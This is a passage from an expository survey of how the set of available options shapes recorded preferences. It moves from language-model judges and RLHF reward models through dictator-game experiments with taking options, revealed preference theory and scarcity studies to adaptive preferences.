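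The two models give the same predictions when both clips start from the same point, end the task and have predictable results. This is true for most chatbots, where people compare two finished replies to the same request. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues expect the difference to matter more when developers train language models on longer sequences of decisions. The researchers also found that people can learn to judge in either way. Participants followed the intended model closely when they saw its quantities on the screen or had been trained to use it. Rewording the question also helped, but only in some settings. The way a preference is collected therefore partly determines whether it depends on the other available routes.

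### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, and these models also show context effects. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested two Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback, a public data set with several replies to each prompt. Each model ranked replies A, B and C, then A, B and D, and the researchers counted how often the order of A and B reversed.

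| Judge | A and B shown first | C or D shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Counting only reversals misses smaller shifts in the odds. But the researchers don't report how often a judge reversed its choice when shown the same three replies twice, so some of the reversals may be close calls that any small change would flip. They also didn't check whether A or B dominated C or D. The results show that the third reply affects the judge's choice, especially when the judge reads it first, but they don't show that an attraction effect is the cause.

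In the same paper, seeing even one other reply changed the judgments. The researchers took the reply a judge had liked less and rewrote it to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. When the judges compared the two replies side by side, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases. When they scored each reply separately from 1 to 7, they switched in only about 9%. Separate scores are partly more stable because they are coarse. On another set of prompts, where two replies were equally good by design, the judges gave them identical scores 85 to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of direct comparisons. Coarseness doesn't explain all of the stability, because judges who scored replies separately also still rated the better reply higher when the worse one sounded more assertive, while judges who compared them directly often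 did not.

These figures describe language models and do not estimate how often human annotators would reverse their preferences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave language models real people's answers to more than 500 questions, then had the models imitate those people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's responses and the imitation's was only about 0.20, and the imitations were more rational than the people they imitated.

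The PRISM ratings are more suitable human data, but Bakshi and colleagues didn't identify any answers in them that one rival dominated but another didn't. The human evidence for the attraction and compromise effects still comes mainly from studies of product choices and simple perceptual tasks.

### Scores that depend on the menu

A standard reward model can't represent any of these effects. Another approach is to let the score depend on the menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, do this with a neural network that builds an option's score from separate terms:

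s(A in M) = v(A) + [sum of v(A | j) over each other option j] + [sum of v(A | j, k) over each pair of other options] + …

Here v(A) is A's own value, v(A | j) is the change that option j causes, and v(A | j, k) is the further change when j and k are both present. The softmax converts the scores to shares. In an attraction effect, v(target | decoy) is positive. In a similarity effect, v(A | j) is negative for an option j that resembles A. The compromise effect needs a term for pairs, because an option is in the middle only if there is another on each side of it. Developers can limit how many other options may interact, which makes the result easier to interpret.

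Choices don't reveal all these terms individually, because only differences between scores affect the shares. They do reveal the log-odds shift, which in this notation is

shift from adding C = v(A | C) + v(A | B, C) − v(B | C) − v(B | A, C)

Pairwise data can't reveal this shift, however flexible the model, because A, B and C never appear together in them.

Ideally, the data would include choices from every possible menu. Zhang and colleagues simulated this for four soft drinks, with 2,000 choices from each of the 11 menus of two or more drinks. The model correctly recovered that Pepsi's presence makes Coke less likely to be chosen relative to 7-Up and Sprite. With 20 options there would be more than a million menus, but describing options by shared features and limiting the interactions between them can reduce the data the model needs. In data on shopping trips around San Francisco, a version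 limited to single options and pairs fitted almost exactly as well as one with every interaction.

Including context improved predictions modestly in a larger test on 275,609 hotel bookings, with up to 38 hotels on a menu. On bookings held back from training, the typical probability that DeepHalo gave to the hotel the customer chose was 8.0%, compared with 7.6% for the best neural network that ignored context. The researchers used hotel, travel and simulated data, and did not test the model on comparisons of AI replies. Those would be harder to use because the model learns from similar options that appear in different sets, and a reply often appears in only one comparison.

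Even with perfect data, a developer has to decide which score to train on. A chatbot user usually sees one reply and no alternatives, so the most relevant score for reply A is its own value, v(A). But the log-odds in a pairwise comparison equal v(A) + v(A | B) − v(B) − v(B | A). They combine how good each reply is with how good it looks beside the other, and the developer can't separate the two from choices alone.

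## Adding a chance to take when people divide money

Adding options can change how people treat each other as well as which products they choose. Economists have studied this with the *dictator game*, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide money with an anonymous stranger who has no say.

### Why giving looked like a stable preference

A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing. But according to *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), more than 60% usually give something, and the average gift is about 20% of the money. Many economists took these gifts as evidence that people care about fairness. They built models in which each person ranks *allocations*, meaning pairs of payoffs such as $10 for me and $5 for you. In models of *inequity aversion*, for example, people dislike having more or less than the other player.

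Giving was therefore consistent with standard theory. Cox, List and colleagues (2024) point out in *Moral Costs and Rational Choice* that the mathematics of preferences is the same whether the two goods are my hot dogs and my hamburgers or my hamburgers and yours.

In these models, only the final payoffs matter. Someone who prefers $7.50 each to a split of $10 and $5 will prefer it whatever other divisions are possible. If that is right, a researcher can learn people's rankings from one game and use them to predict their choices in another.

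### Letting dictators take

List tested this with students at the University of Maryland. Both players started with $5, and the dictator received another $5. One group of dictators could pass any part of the extra $5 to the other player, in steps of 50 cents. A second group could do the same or take $1 from the other player, and a third could give or take up to $5. In the table, a negative transfer means the dictator took money.

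| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share giving | Median transfer | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.00 | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$4.50 | −$2.48 |

The other two groups could make every gift that the first group could, but adding the single option of taking $1 halved the share of dictators who gave.

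Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, reports similar results from an experiment that predates List's. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Bardsley found that letting dictators take money could reverse their generosity.

### What the smaller menu predicts

Most models of fairness assume that each person has a favorite transfer and likes other transfers less the further they are from it. Suppose an analyst fits such a model to the giving-only group. The 17 dictators who gave something can still make their favorite transfer when taking is possible, so they should give the same amount. Only the 7 who gave nothing might change, because some may have wanted to take. The model therefore predicts that 71% will give on all three menus, which is 36 percentage points too high for the second group and 61 points too high for the third.

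Only those seven people should lower the average transfer. If all of them took $1, the average would be $1.33 − 0.29 × $1, or $1.04. If all of them took $5, it would be −$0.13. The actual averages were $0.33 and −$2.48. The giving-only group had just 24 people, so the true share of givers could be anywhere from about 50% to 85%, but even 50% is higher than the share in either of the other groups.

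An analyst could keep a fixed ranking by dropping the assumption about its shape. For example, a dictator might prefer taking $1 to giving $2, and giving $2 to giving nothing. This person gives $2 in the first game and takes $1 in the second. The ranking is odd because giving nothing, the middle option, is the worst of the three, but it isn't contradictory. Cox and colleagues conclude that List's and Bardsley's results rule out the usual shape of preferences but not every stable ranking.

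Suppose a dictator gives $2 when only giving is allowed, but neither gives nor takes when taking is also allowed. No stable ranking can explain both choices, because the dictator prefers giving $2 to giving nothing in the first game and reverses that preference in the second. This violates Sen's contraction consistency. If enough people choose this way, the share who transfer nothing rises when taking is added.

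This happened in Botswana when Drouvelis (2023), in *Dictator giving and taking*, repeated List's three games with 165 dictators. In the giving-only game, 8% transferred nothing, compared with about 26% when dictators could also take 1 Pula (about 9 US cents). Each of these two groups had 53 dictators, and the rise is more than twice its standard error.

Only about 9% took the 1 Pula. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the other 91% would have split as they did in the giving-only game, with 84% giving something and 7% giving nothing, but only 64% gave something. The log-odds of giving something over nothing fell by about 1.6, though this estimate is imprecise because so few people gave nothing in the giving-only game.

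### Does the effect hold elsewhere?

*Give and Take in Dictator Games* (Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2012) reports the largest of these experiments, with 430 dictators from the general adult population of Denmark. The dictators took part online and divided larger sums than those in Maryland. Each pair had 300 kroner, about $50, of which the dictator provisionally held 200.

The table gives average transfers as a percentage of the largest gift allowed. The last column extends the calculation for List's data to all the experiments. It gives the lowest possible average if everyone who gives in the giving-only game still gives the same amount when taking is allowed.

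| Game | Share giving without taking option | Share giving with taking option | Average transfer without | Average transfer with | Lowest average if givers don't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, take $1 | 71% | 35% | 27% | 7% | 21% |
| Maryland, take up to $5 | 71% | 10% | 27% | −50% | −3% |
| Denmark, take up to 100 kroner | 74% | 34% | 29% | −21% | 3% |
| Botswana, take 1 Pula | 92% | 64% | 45% | 27% | 45% |
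| Botswana, take up to 10 Pula | 92% | 64% | 45% | 13% | 38% |

The average fell below the limit in every case. The Danish result is the most reliable, because each group had more than 100 people. Cappelen and colleagues also found no significant differences in the effect by sex, age or education.

Drouvelis reports a smaller effect in Botswana than in Maryland, and suggests that *botho*, a local ideal of solidarity and sharing, may explain why people there gave more. The difference was largest when dictators could take as much as they could give, which lowered the average transfer by 32 percentage points in Botswana and 76 in Maryland. Letting them take a smaller amount lowered it by 19 points in Botswana and, by List's figures, 20 in Maryland. Drouvelis gives a lower average for that Maryland group than List does, $0.09 instead of $0.33, which would make the drop 25 points.

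*The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (Zhang and Ortmann, 2014) found that the option to take significantly reduced giving. The paper reanalyzed the largest survey of dictator games, Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which had found no statistically significant effect and so seemed to contradict the experiments above. Zhang and Ortmann confirmed most of Engel's results but traced this one to how he had coded the taking option.

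Cox and colleagues see the same pattern in a game where the recipient can respond. In the *investment game*, one player can send money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. A variant also lets both players take money. First players sent an average of $5.97 when they could only send and $4.00 when they could also take, excluding those who took. If people had a fixed ranking of the usual shape, the second average would be higher, because those who want to take would send nothing in the first game and lower its average, but are excluded from the second.

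### Calling it taking instead of giving

An experimenter can also introduce taking without adding any new outcome. Suppose there is $20 to divide. In one version the dictator starts with all of it and can give some away, and in another the recipient starts with it and the dictator can take some. Both games allow the same final divisions. Leaving the recipient $5 means giving $5 in the first and taking $15 in the second. In List's experiment, by contrast, dictators who could take were able to leave the other player with less than $5, which the giving-only group could not do.

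*Taking games* (Flage, 2024) combined the results of 39 experiments in which dictators took money instead of giving it. Recipients ended up with about 35.5% of the money in the taking versions and 27.5% in ordinary dictator games. Describing the choice as taking therefore makes people somewhat more generous, while adding a chance to take makes them less generous. Flage's result shows that people care about how they reach an outcome as well as about the outcome, but it doesn't test how preferences carry over to a larger menu.

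Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014), in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games*, varied in steps how much of $20 each player started with, while keeping the possible final divisions the same. Recipients ended with an average of $4.05 when the dictator started with all the money and $6.31 when the recipient did. If dictators cared only about final payoffs, the two averages should be the same.

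Many people seem to dislike taking. *Taking aversion* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2018) describes a later experiment in which over 85% of dictators chose a giving game over a taking game with the same possible payoffs. On average, they were willing to give up more than 31% of their money to avoid taking.

This dislike can't explain List's result by itself, because someone who dislikes taking can ignore the option and give as before. The option must also change what people feel they owe. People may enjoy feeling generous and find leaving someone's money alone as satisfying as giving. Once taking is possible, a dictator can then feel generous without giving anything. Korenok and colleagues show that this could produce List's result, but their own data count against it. Recipients did better when dictators had to take more to reach the same division, which would not have happened if not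 taking felt the same as giving.

### Does the menu tell dictators whose money it is?

Dictators in List's experiment were given the money without earning it and may have been unsure whose it was. They could have read the option to take from the other player as a sign that all the money was rightfully theirs. A dictator who would otherwise have shared it as common property might then keep or take more.

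Cappelen and colleagues tested this explanation by having some pairs earn the money. Each player counted orange cells in grids and received 150 kroner for 12 correct answers, so both had done the same work for the same pay. If unclear ownership caused the effect, the effect should have disappeared in these pairs. But the option to take still lowered the share of dictators giving from 71% to 36%, compared with a drop from 74% to 34% when nobody had earned anything. The difference between the two drops was 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9. Earning the money could therefore have weakened the effect somewhat, but unclear ownership is not the main cause.

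People took less when the money had been earned, but giving did not recover. In List's fourth group, 47 dictators could give or take up to $5 after both players had worked for their money. Two thirds neither gave nor took, and only 6% gave anything. The average transfer was −$1.00, compared with −$2.48 when the money was unearned.

### Does the menu tell dictators what is expected?

A student who receives $5 from an experimenter, along with a form for passing some of it on, may conclude that the point is to pass some on. Psychologists call this an *experimenter demand effect*. When the form also allows taking, the student may conclude something different. Bardsley thinks this explanation fits his data best. If he is right, giving in these games is a product of the experiment.

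Some studies of ordinary dictator games support him. Carpenter, Liati and Vickery, in *They Come to Play*, removed as many social reasons for giving as they could and found that people gave the same amounts. The blog post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes a field study in which 60 people who did not know they were in an experiment had a chance to share chips with a stranger, and none did. The post warns against concluding much from one study of one population.

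In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) offered dictators $9 to leave a $10 game, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn of the game. About a third were willing to accept. They could have stayed and kept $9 while giving $1, or kept all $10, so no one who only wanted more money for either player would leave. Leaving makes sense for someone who would have given only because the situation called for it.

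None of these three studies added a chance to take, so they provide evidence about why people give in the laboratory, but only indirect evidence about why they stop giving when they can also take. The Danish results are harder to explain by pressure from an experimenter, because participants played at home and the researchers could not identify them, though participants still knew it was a study.

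List prefers an explanation based on social norms. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice when dictators can only give, but it looks moderate, to them and to any observer, when they can also take $5. Unlike experimenter demand, this effect should also occur outside the laboratory, wherever people judge an action against the alternatives. The experiments with taking options do little to distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that dictators will give less.

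### Measuring selfishness from the worst option

Cox and colleagues turn List's idea into a theory that can make predictions. They assume that people judge a division against a *moral reference point*, which depends on two things an observer can see: how much each player starts with, and each player's minimum payoff, defined as what that player gets when the other gets as much as possible. For each player,

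reference point = λ × minimum payoff + (1 − λ) × starting payoff

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ from person to person. The theory's main assumption is that when one player's reference point rises and the other's doesn't, the first player ends up with at least as much as before.

In List's experiment the recipient always starts with $5. The least the recipient can end up with is $5 when dictators can only give, $4 when they can take $1, and $0 when they can take $5. If λ is one half, the recipient's reference point falls from $5.00 to $4.50 and then to $2.50. The dictator's reference point stays the same, because a dictator who gives the full $5 always keeps $5. The theory therefore predicts that recipients will get less, or at least no more, when dictators can take more, but it doesn't predict how much less. This limitation matters for the results from Botswana, where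 being able to take 1 Pula reduced the share of givers as much as being able to take 10.

The researchers tested the theory with 306 dictators, who each made two decisions about dividing $30. In one comparison, dictators started with $19 and recipients with $11. Some dictators could give up to $8, while others could give or take up to $8. As in List's experiment, dictators who could take kept more, by an estimated $2.20. The researchers counted everyone who took money as wanting to keep at least $19, however much they took, so large amounts taken did not inflate the estimate.

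Adding the option to give had the opposite effect. The same dictators kept an average of $20.53 when they could only take and $19.63 when they could also give. These averages exclude people who took nothing in the take-only game and gave in the larger one, because a stable ranking of the options easily explains that switch. The $0.90 difference is small, and one of the two statistical tests fell just short of significance.

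The starting point also seemed to affect how people saw an equal split. Only 5% of dictators chose $15 each when this meant giving away $8, the most they could. When they started with $11 and the recipient with $19, so that an equal split meant taking $4, 30% chose it. If people had fixed preferences of the usual shape, the equal split should have been more common in the first game, because anyone who wanted to give more than $8 would also have chosen it.

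But when Cox and colleagues changed only the starting point and kept the possible divisions the same, the amount dictators kept did not reliably differ: $19.79 if they had to give and $19.67 if they had to take. Korenok and colleagues moved the starting point much further, and their experiment gives this part of the theory more support.

### When recipients can opt out

Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, suspected that choices in the dictator game depend so much on the options available because the game is unlike anything in ordinary life. People seldom receive money to share with a passive stranger, so they have to look for clues about what is appropriate. The researchers made the game more like a request for help by letting recipients decide whether to enter it.

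The experiment involved 288 Czech students in 144 pairs. Dictators started with 375 tokens, worth €15, and recipients with 125. Dictators could give up to 200 tokens, and in half the games they could also take up to 75. For some pairs a random device decided whether the game took place, while for others the recipient decided.

| Who decided whether to play | Share giving, no taking | Share giving, taking allowed | Average transfer, no taking | Average transfer, taking allowed |
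|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random device | 64% | 42% | 31.8 | −5.9 |
| Recipient | 50% | 43% | 41.7 | −8.1 |

The option to take lowered the share of dictators who gave by 22 percentage points when recipients were passive and by 7 points when recipients had chosen to play. Dictators' beliefs about what recipients expected followed a similar pattern. With passive recipients, the transfer they thought the recipient expected fell from 25 tokens to −17, meaning that 17 tokens would be taken. With recipients who had chosen to play, it fell from 44 to 24, but this drop was not statistically significant. These results fit the view that the available options affect giving partly by changing what people think others expect.

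However, the evidence that opting in makes giving more stable is weak. The two drops in the share of dictators who gave differ by 15 percentage points with a standard error of 16, so chance could easily explain the gap. When taking was allowed, almost the same share gave in both versions, so the drop was smaller with willing recipients only because fewer dictators gave to them in the giving-only game. Average transfers fell by 50 tokens with willing recipients and by 38 with passive ones, so on this measure the option to take mattered at least as much when recipients had chosen to play.

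### Adding and removing single divisions

Most of these experiments extend the menu at one end, which changes both the worst option and the range of choices. Cox, Deck and colleagues (2025), in *Poking Holes and Adding Points in Dictator Games*, instead removed some divisions from the dictator's menu, added others, and varied the starting payoffs. They designed the games so that at most one of three theories could fit the results: stable rankings, moral reference points, or *loss aversion*, in which people weigh losses from their starting point more heavily than gains. None of the three fully explained the results, partly because dictators in some games behaved differently from those in earlier studies. The researchers attribute this to differences in how the studies were run. An analyst predicting how people will divide money on a new menu would therefore need to match the original experiment's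 procedure as well as its payoffs.

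## What scarcity does to recorded preferences

In a dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum, so every dollar they keep is a dollar the other player doesn't get. Most choices have a similar limit on money, time or space. A choice made under a tight limit shows how someone trades one thing for another at that limit, but it may show little about what they would do if the limit were looser or they had new options.

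### Trade-offs at one budget

Suppose a person has 10 hours of an assistant's time and splits them evenly between two tasks, A and B. The *marginal rate of substitution* is the rate at which the person could give up time on B for a little more time on A and be equally well off. If their utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where *a* and *b* are the hours for each task, this rate is *b*/*a*. With 2 hours on A and 8 on B, the rate would be 4, so the person would gain by moving time to A, since each extra hour on A takes only one from B. They stop at 5 hours each, where the rate is 1, and the record of their choice shows the rate only at that split.

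Under the logarithmic utility, more help is always better, although each extra hour adds less. Another person may reach *satiation*, the point beyond which more of something adds nothing or becomes a nuisance. For example, the utility −(*a* − 5)² − (*b* − 5)² peaks at 5 hours each. With 10 hours or fewer to divide, both utilities predict an even split. With 20 hours, the logarithmic utility predicts 10 and 10, while the person who reaches satiation uses 5 and 5 and leaves 10 hours unused.

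Changing the rate at which A trades against B can distinguish the two. If each hour of A uses up two hours of a 10-hour allowance, the logarithms predict 2.5 hours of A and 5 of B, while the satiated person takes 3 and 4. But even a full record of choices at 10 hours or less can't show what someone would choose with 20, because they could choose as the logarithms predict up to 10 hours and lose interest after that.

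### A third task

Now suppose the assistant learns to do task C, and the person still has 10 hours. Two goods are *substitutes* if having more of one makes extra units of the other less valuable, and *complements* if it makes them more valuable. The best way to divide the hours depends on whether C is a substitute for A or a complement to it.

| Utility | C and A are | Hours on A | Hours on B | Hours on C |
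|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(*a* + 1.2*c*) + ln *b* | Substitutes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ln *a* + ln *b* + ln(1 + *c*) | Neither | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.67 |
| ln *a* + ln *b* + ln(1 + *ac*) | Complements | 5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

With the utility in the top row, an hour of C counts as much as 1.2 hours of A, so C replaces A entirely. In the middle row, C takes time equally from both old tasks. In the bottom row, C makes work on A more valuable, so the hours spent on A stay the same and the hours spent on B fall by almost half.

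When *c* is zero, all three formulas reduce to ln *a* + ln *b*. They therefore agree on every choice made without C, regardless of how many hours are available or how long each task takes, and no amount of data on A and B alone can show which formula is right. The analyst needs either some choices made with C available or a good reason to think C resembles A, as when one reply nearly duplicates another.

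Comparisons of chatbot replies also have budgets, such as length, though these usually go unrecorded. An annotator who compares 200-word answers, some with more explanation and some with more examples, shows how they trade one for the other at about that length. A 1,000-word answer may contain as much of both as the annotator wants. If the chatbot learns to draw diagrams, a diagram could replace the explanation or make it more useful.

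### What several budgets can bound

*Revealed preference theory* infers preferences from purchases without assuming a formula for utility. If someone buys one bundle of goods when another cost no more, they reveal that they like the one they bought at least as much. If the other cost strictly less, they like theirs more, because they could have bought the cheaper bundle and a little extra. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out cycles in these rankings that include a strict preference. *Afriat's theorem* (1967) states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the theorem and its many extensions.

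Suppose someone has $10 a day to spend on help from A and B. On Monday A costs $1 an hour and B costs $2, and they buy 2 hours of A and 4 of B. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and they buy 4 hours of A and 2 of B. On each day the other day's bundle would have cost only $8. Their purchases imply that they prefer each bundle to the other, so no increasing utility function explains both choices.

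*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a common measure of such failures, the critical cost efficiency index. Under this index, a bundle counts as passed over only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the person spent. The score is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Perfect consistency scores 1, and the Monday and Tuesday purchases score 0.8.

If a person's choices are consistent, their past purchases can narrow down what they will buy on a new budget. Suppose that when tasks A and B each cost $1 an hour, a person buys 5 hours of each, spending $10 in total. When A costs $3 an hour and B costs $1, they spend $18 on 3 hours of A and 9 of B. How will they spend $15 if A costs $2 an hour and B costs $1?

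Both earlier bundles would now cost exactly $15, so whatever the person buys must be at least as good as either. A bundle with more than 5 hours of A would have cost less than $10 when both prices were $1, but the person chose 5 and 5 then, so choosing that bundle over 5 and 5 now would contradict the earlier choice. Buying fewer than 3 hours of A would similarly contradict the $18 purchase. They must therefore buy between 3 and 5 hours of A, whereas the budget alone allows 0 to 7.5. The logarithmic utility, which fits both earlier purchases, predicts 3.75.

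*Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (Blundell, Browning and Crawford, 2008) uses this reasoning to derive the tightest possible bounds on consumers' responses to price changes. *A Nonparametric Revealed Preference Approach to Measuring the Value of Environmental Quality* notes that these bounds are tighter when the new prices are close to prices already observed.

To rule out a bundle, the analyst has to show that the person passed it over when it was cheaper. This isn't possible for a bundle that includes C, because it had no earlier price. If the person can still afford their old bundle and their tastes are stable, adding C can't make them worse off. But the analyst can't use the old purchases to put an upper limit on how much C they will buy.

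Afriat's theorem doesn't settle the question of satiation either. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would explain any purchases. To rule this out, the theorem assumes that every bundle has a better one nearby. Someone who wants exactly 5 hours of each task violates that assumption.

People seldom satisfy GARP over many choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three goods at changing prices. Only 20 people were consistent throughout, although the average efficiency index was 0.87. Fifty choices are a severe test because a single inconsistency is enough to fail. Consistency was still a useful approximation. The researchers trained Amazon's forecasting model Chronos-2 on simulated shoppers who never violated GARP, then used it to predict the participants'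 later choices. Its error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next choice and 17 to 18% lower over the next 5 to 15. These predictions were for new prices of the same three goods, so they did not test the effect of adding a fourth.

Economists have also given such budgets to language models. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997 in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). That is higher than people score in comparable experiments, but each choice involved only two goods. Andrews also warns that consistent choices can follow from a terrible utility function. These experiments test how language models spend a budget, not how reward models score responses. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no known study runs GARP tests directly on policies trained with the alternative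 preference objectives it reviews.

### The value of a new cereal

Economists can estimate the value of a new good from what people buy after its launch. Hausman (1994), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, did this for Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. As Nevo (2012) explains in *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, the analyst first estimates how demand for the cereal depends on prices, then calculates its *virtual price*, the price at which nobody would buy any. An unavailable good has the same effect on shoppers as one offered at its virtual price, so the launch is equivalent to a price cut from the virtual price to the actual price.

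Hausman found a virtual price about twice the actual price. He estimated that the US consumer price index could be overstating the price of cereal by about 25% because it left out gains from new brands. When he allowed for imperfect competition between cereal makers, the gain fell to 85% of his earlier estimate and the overstatement to about 20%.

These figures depend on demand at prices no shop has charged. Suppose a 1% price rise cuts sales of a cereal by 2%. If demand follows a straight line, sales reach zero at 1.5 times the current price, and the cereal's value to shoppers, beyond what they pay, is 25% of what they spend on it. If a 1% rise cuts sales by about 2% at every price, sales never reach zero and that value is 100% of spending. Both curves fit the observed sales near the current price, but the second gives four times the value. In real data on new frozen juice products, a utility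 function with a constant elasticity of substitution gives gains about five times as large as a quadratic one.

Even the lower figure requires purchase records for the new good. Hausman's method measures what an added option was worth to people who already had it. Before the launch, an analyst would have had to predict demand for Apple Cinnamon Cheerios from its similarity to other cereals.

### Experiments on scarcity

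In all of these calculations, a smaller budget changes what people can afford but not what they value. Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015), in *Scarcity Frames Value*, tested whether scarcity also changes how people value things. They expected people short of money to judge a purchase against rent, lunch and other needs. Those needs give them a steady standard, so irrelevant details of the setting should affect their judgments less.

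In one test, people read a scenario in which they were lying on a hot beach and a friend offered to fetch them a beer from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. They then stated the most they would pay. The researchers ran the test three times and split each sample at its median income.

| People | Extra for resort beer, higher income | Extra for resort beer, lower income | Difference |
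|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | $1.88 | −$0.93 | $2.81 |
| 578 | $1.40 | $0.33 | $1.07 |
| 1,898 | $1.34 | $0.50 | $0.84 |

In each sample, the place mattered significantly more to people with higher incomes. The difference was smaller in the larger samples, which suggests that the smallest study's estimate was too high.

In another test, researchers asked people whether they would travel 30 minutes to save $50 on a tablet computer. Among 702 people, the share of higher earners willing to go fell from 86% for a $300 tablet to 58% for a $1,000 one. Among lower earners it fell only from 78% to 67%. In the large national sample, the two groups' drops were much closer, at 20 and 15 percentage points.

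People with low incomes differ from others in many ways, so these comparisons can't show that scarcity is the cause. The researchers created scarcity in a trivia game, giving some of 73 players 75 seconds in total and others 250. The players then thought about either their time per round or their time for the whole game, and rated how big a loss 10 seconds would feel. Players with plenty of time gave an average rating of 8.3 out of 11 after thinking about one round and 6.5 after thinking about the whole game. For players with little time, the two averages did not differ significantly.

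This experiment has not replicated well. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated it with about 200 people in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*. A 2022 correction by O'Donnell and colleagues reports a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.22, while the original result corresponds to about 0.26. The experiment was one of 20 scarcity studies they tried to replicate, and they initially reported significant results for only four. Three of those four made people feel financially constrained and then had them make a financial or consumer decision.

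One of the failed replications had people choose several items from a larger set, so it bears directly on added options. *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences* claimed that people's preferences among items become more polarized when the items are scarce. According to FORRT's catalog of replications, people in the new study picked an average of 2.92 different vegetables when vegetables were scarce and 2.86 when they were abundant.

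The comparisons by income have held up better. In a preregistered study during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient*, Isler, Yilmaz and Dulleck (2023) repeated the beer and discount questions with 3,442 people. The setting tended to matter less to people with scarce incomes, particularly when they were thinking about money worries. Shah and colleagues report limits to their own finding. For example, an arbitrary number mentioned before people named a price swayed lower earners as much as higher earners.

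There is fairly good evidence that people with less money depend less on some irrelevant cues, but weak evidence that a few minutes of induced scarcity has the same effect. If scarcity does make people's valuations steadier, a price recorded when money was tight may hold across settings but fail to predict what the same person would pay when money is plentiful, because the setting would then matter more. Shah and colleagues compared different people, so their studies can't show whether this happens when one person's budget grows. None of these experiments involved reward models, and they don't show whether an annotator who is short of time judges replies more consistently.

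### Forgetting what else the money could buy

A budget affects a choice only if the person thinks about other uses for the money. The best of those uses is the *opportunity cost* of a purchase. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues offered people a DVD for $14.99. When the alternative was described as not buying it, 75% said they would buy it. The share fell to 55% when the description added that they would keep the $14.99 for other purchases. The log-odds of buying fell by 0.90 even though the options were the same, since anyone who doesn't buy the DVD keeps the money.

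Most later studies found smaller effects. Across 39 experiments with 12,093 people, a reminder of this kind multiplied the odds of choosing the option it favored by about 1.5. The pooled results show signs that null findings went unpublished. When the original experiments are excluded, the multiplier falls to 1.3 and those signs disappear.

Shah and colleagues' explanation implies that people with little money already have trade-offs in mind, so a reminder should affect them less. In their beer survey, lower earners were more likely to say they mainly considered the other things they couldn't buy if they spent the money. But Plantinga (2015) reports five experiments in which reminders affected poor people as much as rich people. Lower earners' answers may depend less on the setting for some other reason.

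Ignoring opportunity costs affects the record in the same way as overlooking the peanut pack did. An analyst who knows the price and the budget infers that the buyer valued the DVD above anything else $14.99 could buy, but the buyer may never have made that comparison. An annotator who prefers a long reply may also have ignored the time it takes to read, although none of these experiments tested that.

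Whether people notice what they give up can also affect how they later rate their options. Three experiments in *Opportunity Cost Neglect Attenuates the Effect of Choices on Preferences* compared people's ratings of chosen and forgone options after a choice. The gap was larger when the forgone option had been explicit during the choice. Choosing can therefore change the preferences that a later survey records.

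### Coming to want what is available

Scarcity that lasts for years might change preferences more deeply. The political theorist Jon Elster took the title of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Like the fox, people with *adaptive preferences* have stopped wanting what they can't get. Elster meant a change the person doesn't intend, and he distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less.

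If he is right, a small menu partly shapes the preferences recorded on it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being, since people can become content with very little. Nussbaum (2001), in her contribution to a *Symposium on Amartya Sen's philosophy*, applies the idea to women's lives through the example of Jayamma, a laborer at an Indian brick kiln. Jayamma did not protest when women earned less than men for heavier work, because she thought that was how things were. Nussbaum holds that satisfying such preferences doesn't show that a life is going well, and she judges lives by what people are able to do and be.

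One objection is that Jayamma's preferences may never have changed. Someone who accepts low pay because the alternative is no pay would still take higher pay at once if anyone offered it. The philosopher Serene Khader partly shares this worry, arguing that people in deprived circumstances often bargain sensibly within their limits and that outsiders shouldn't assume they can't think for themselves. She reserves the term "adaptive preference" for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably revise in better ones.

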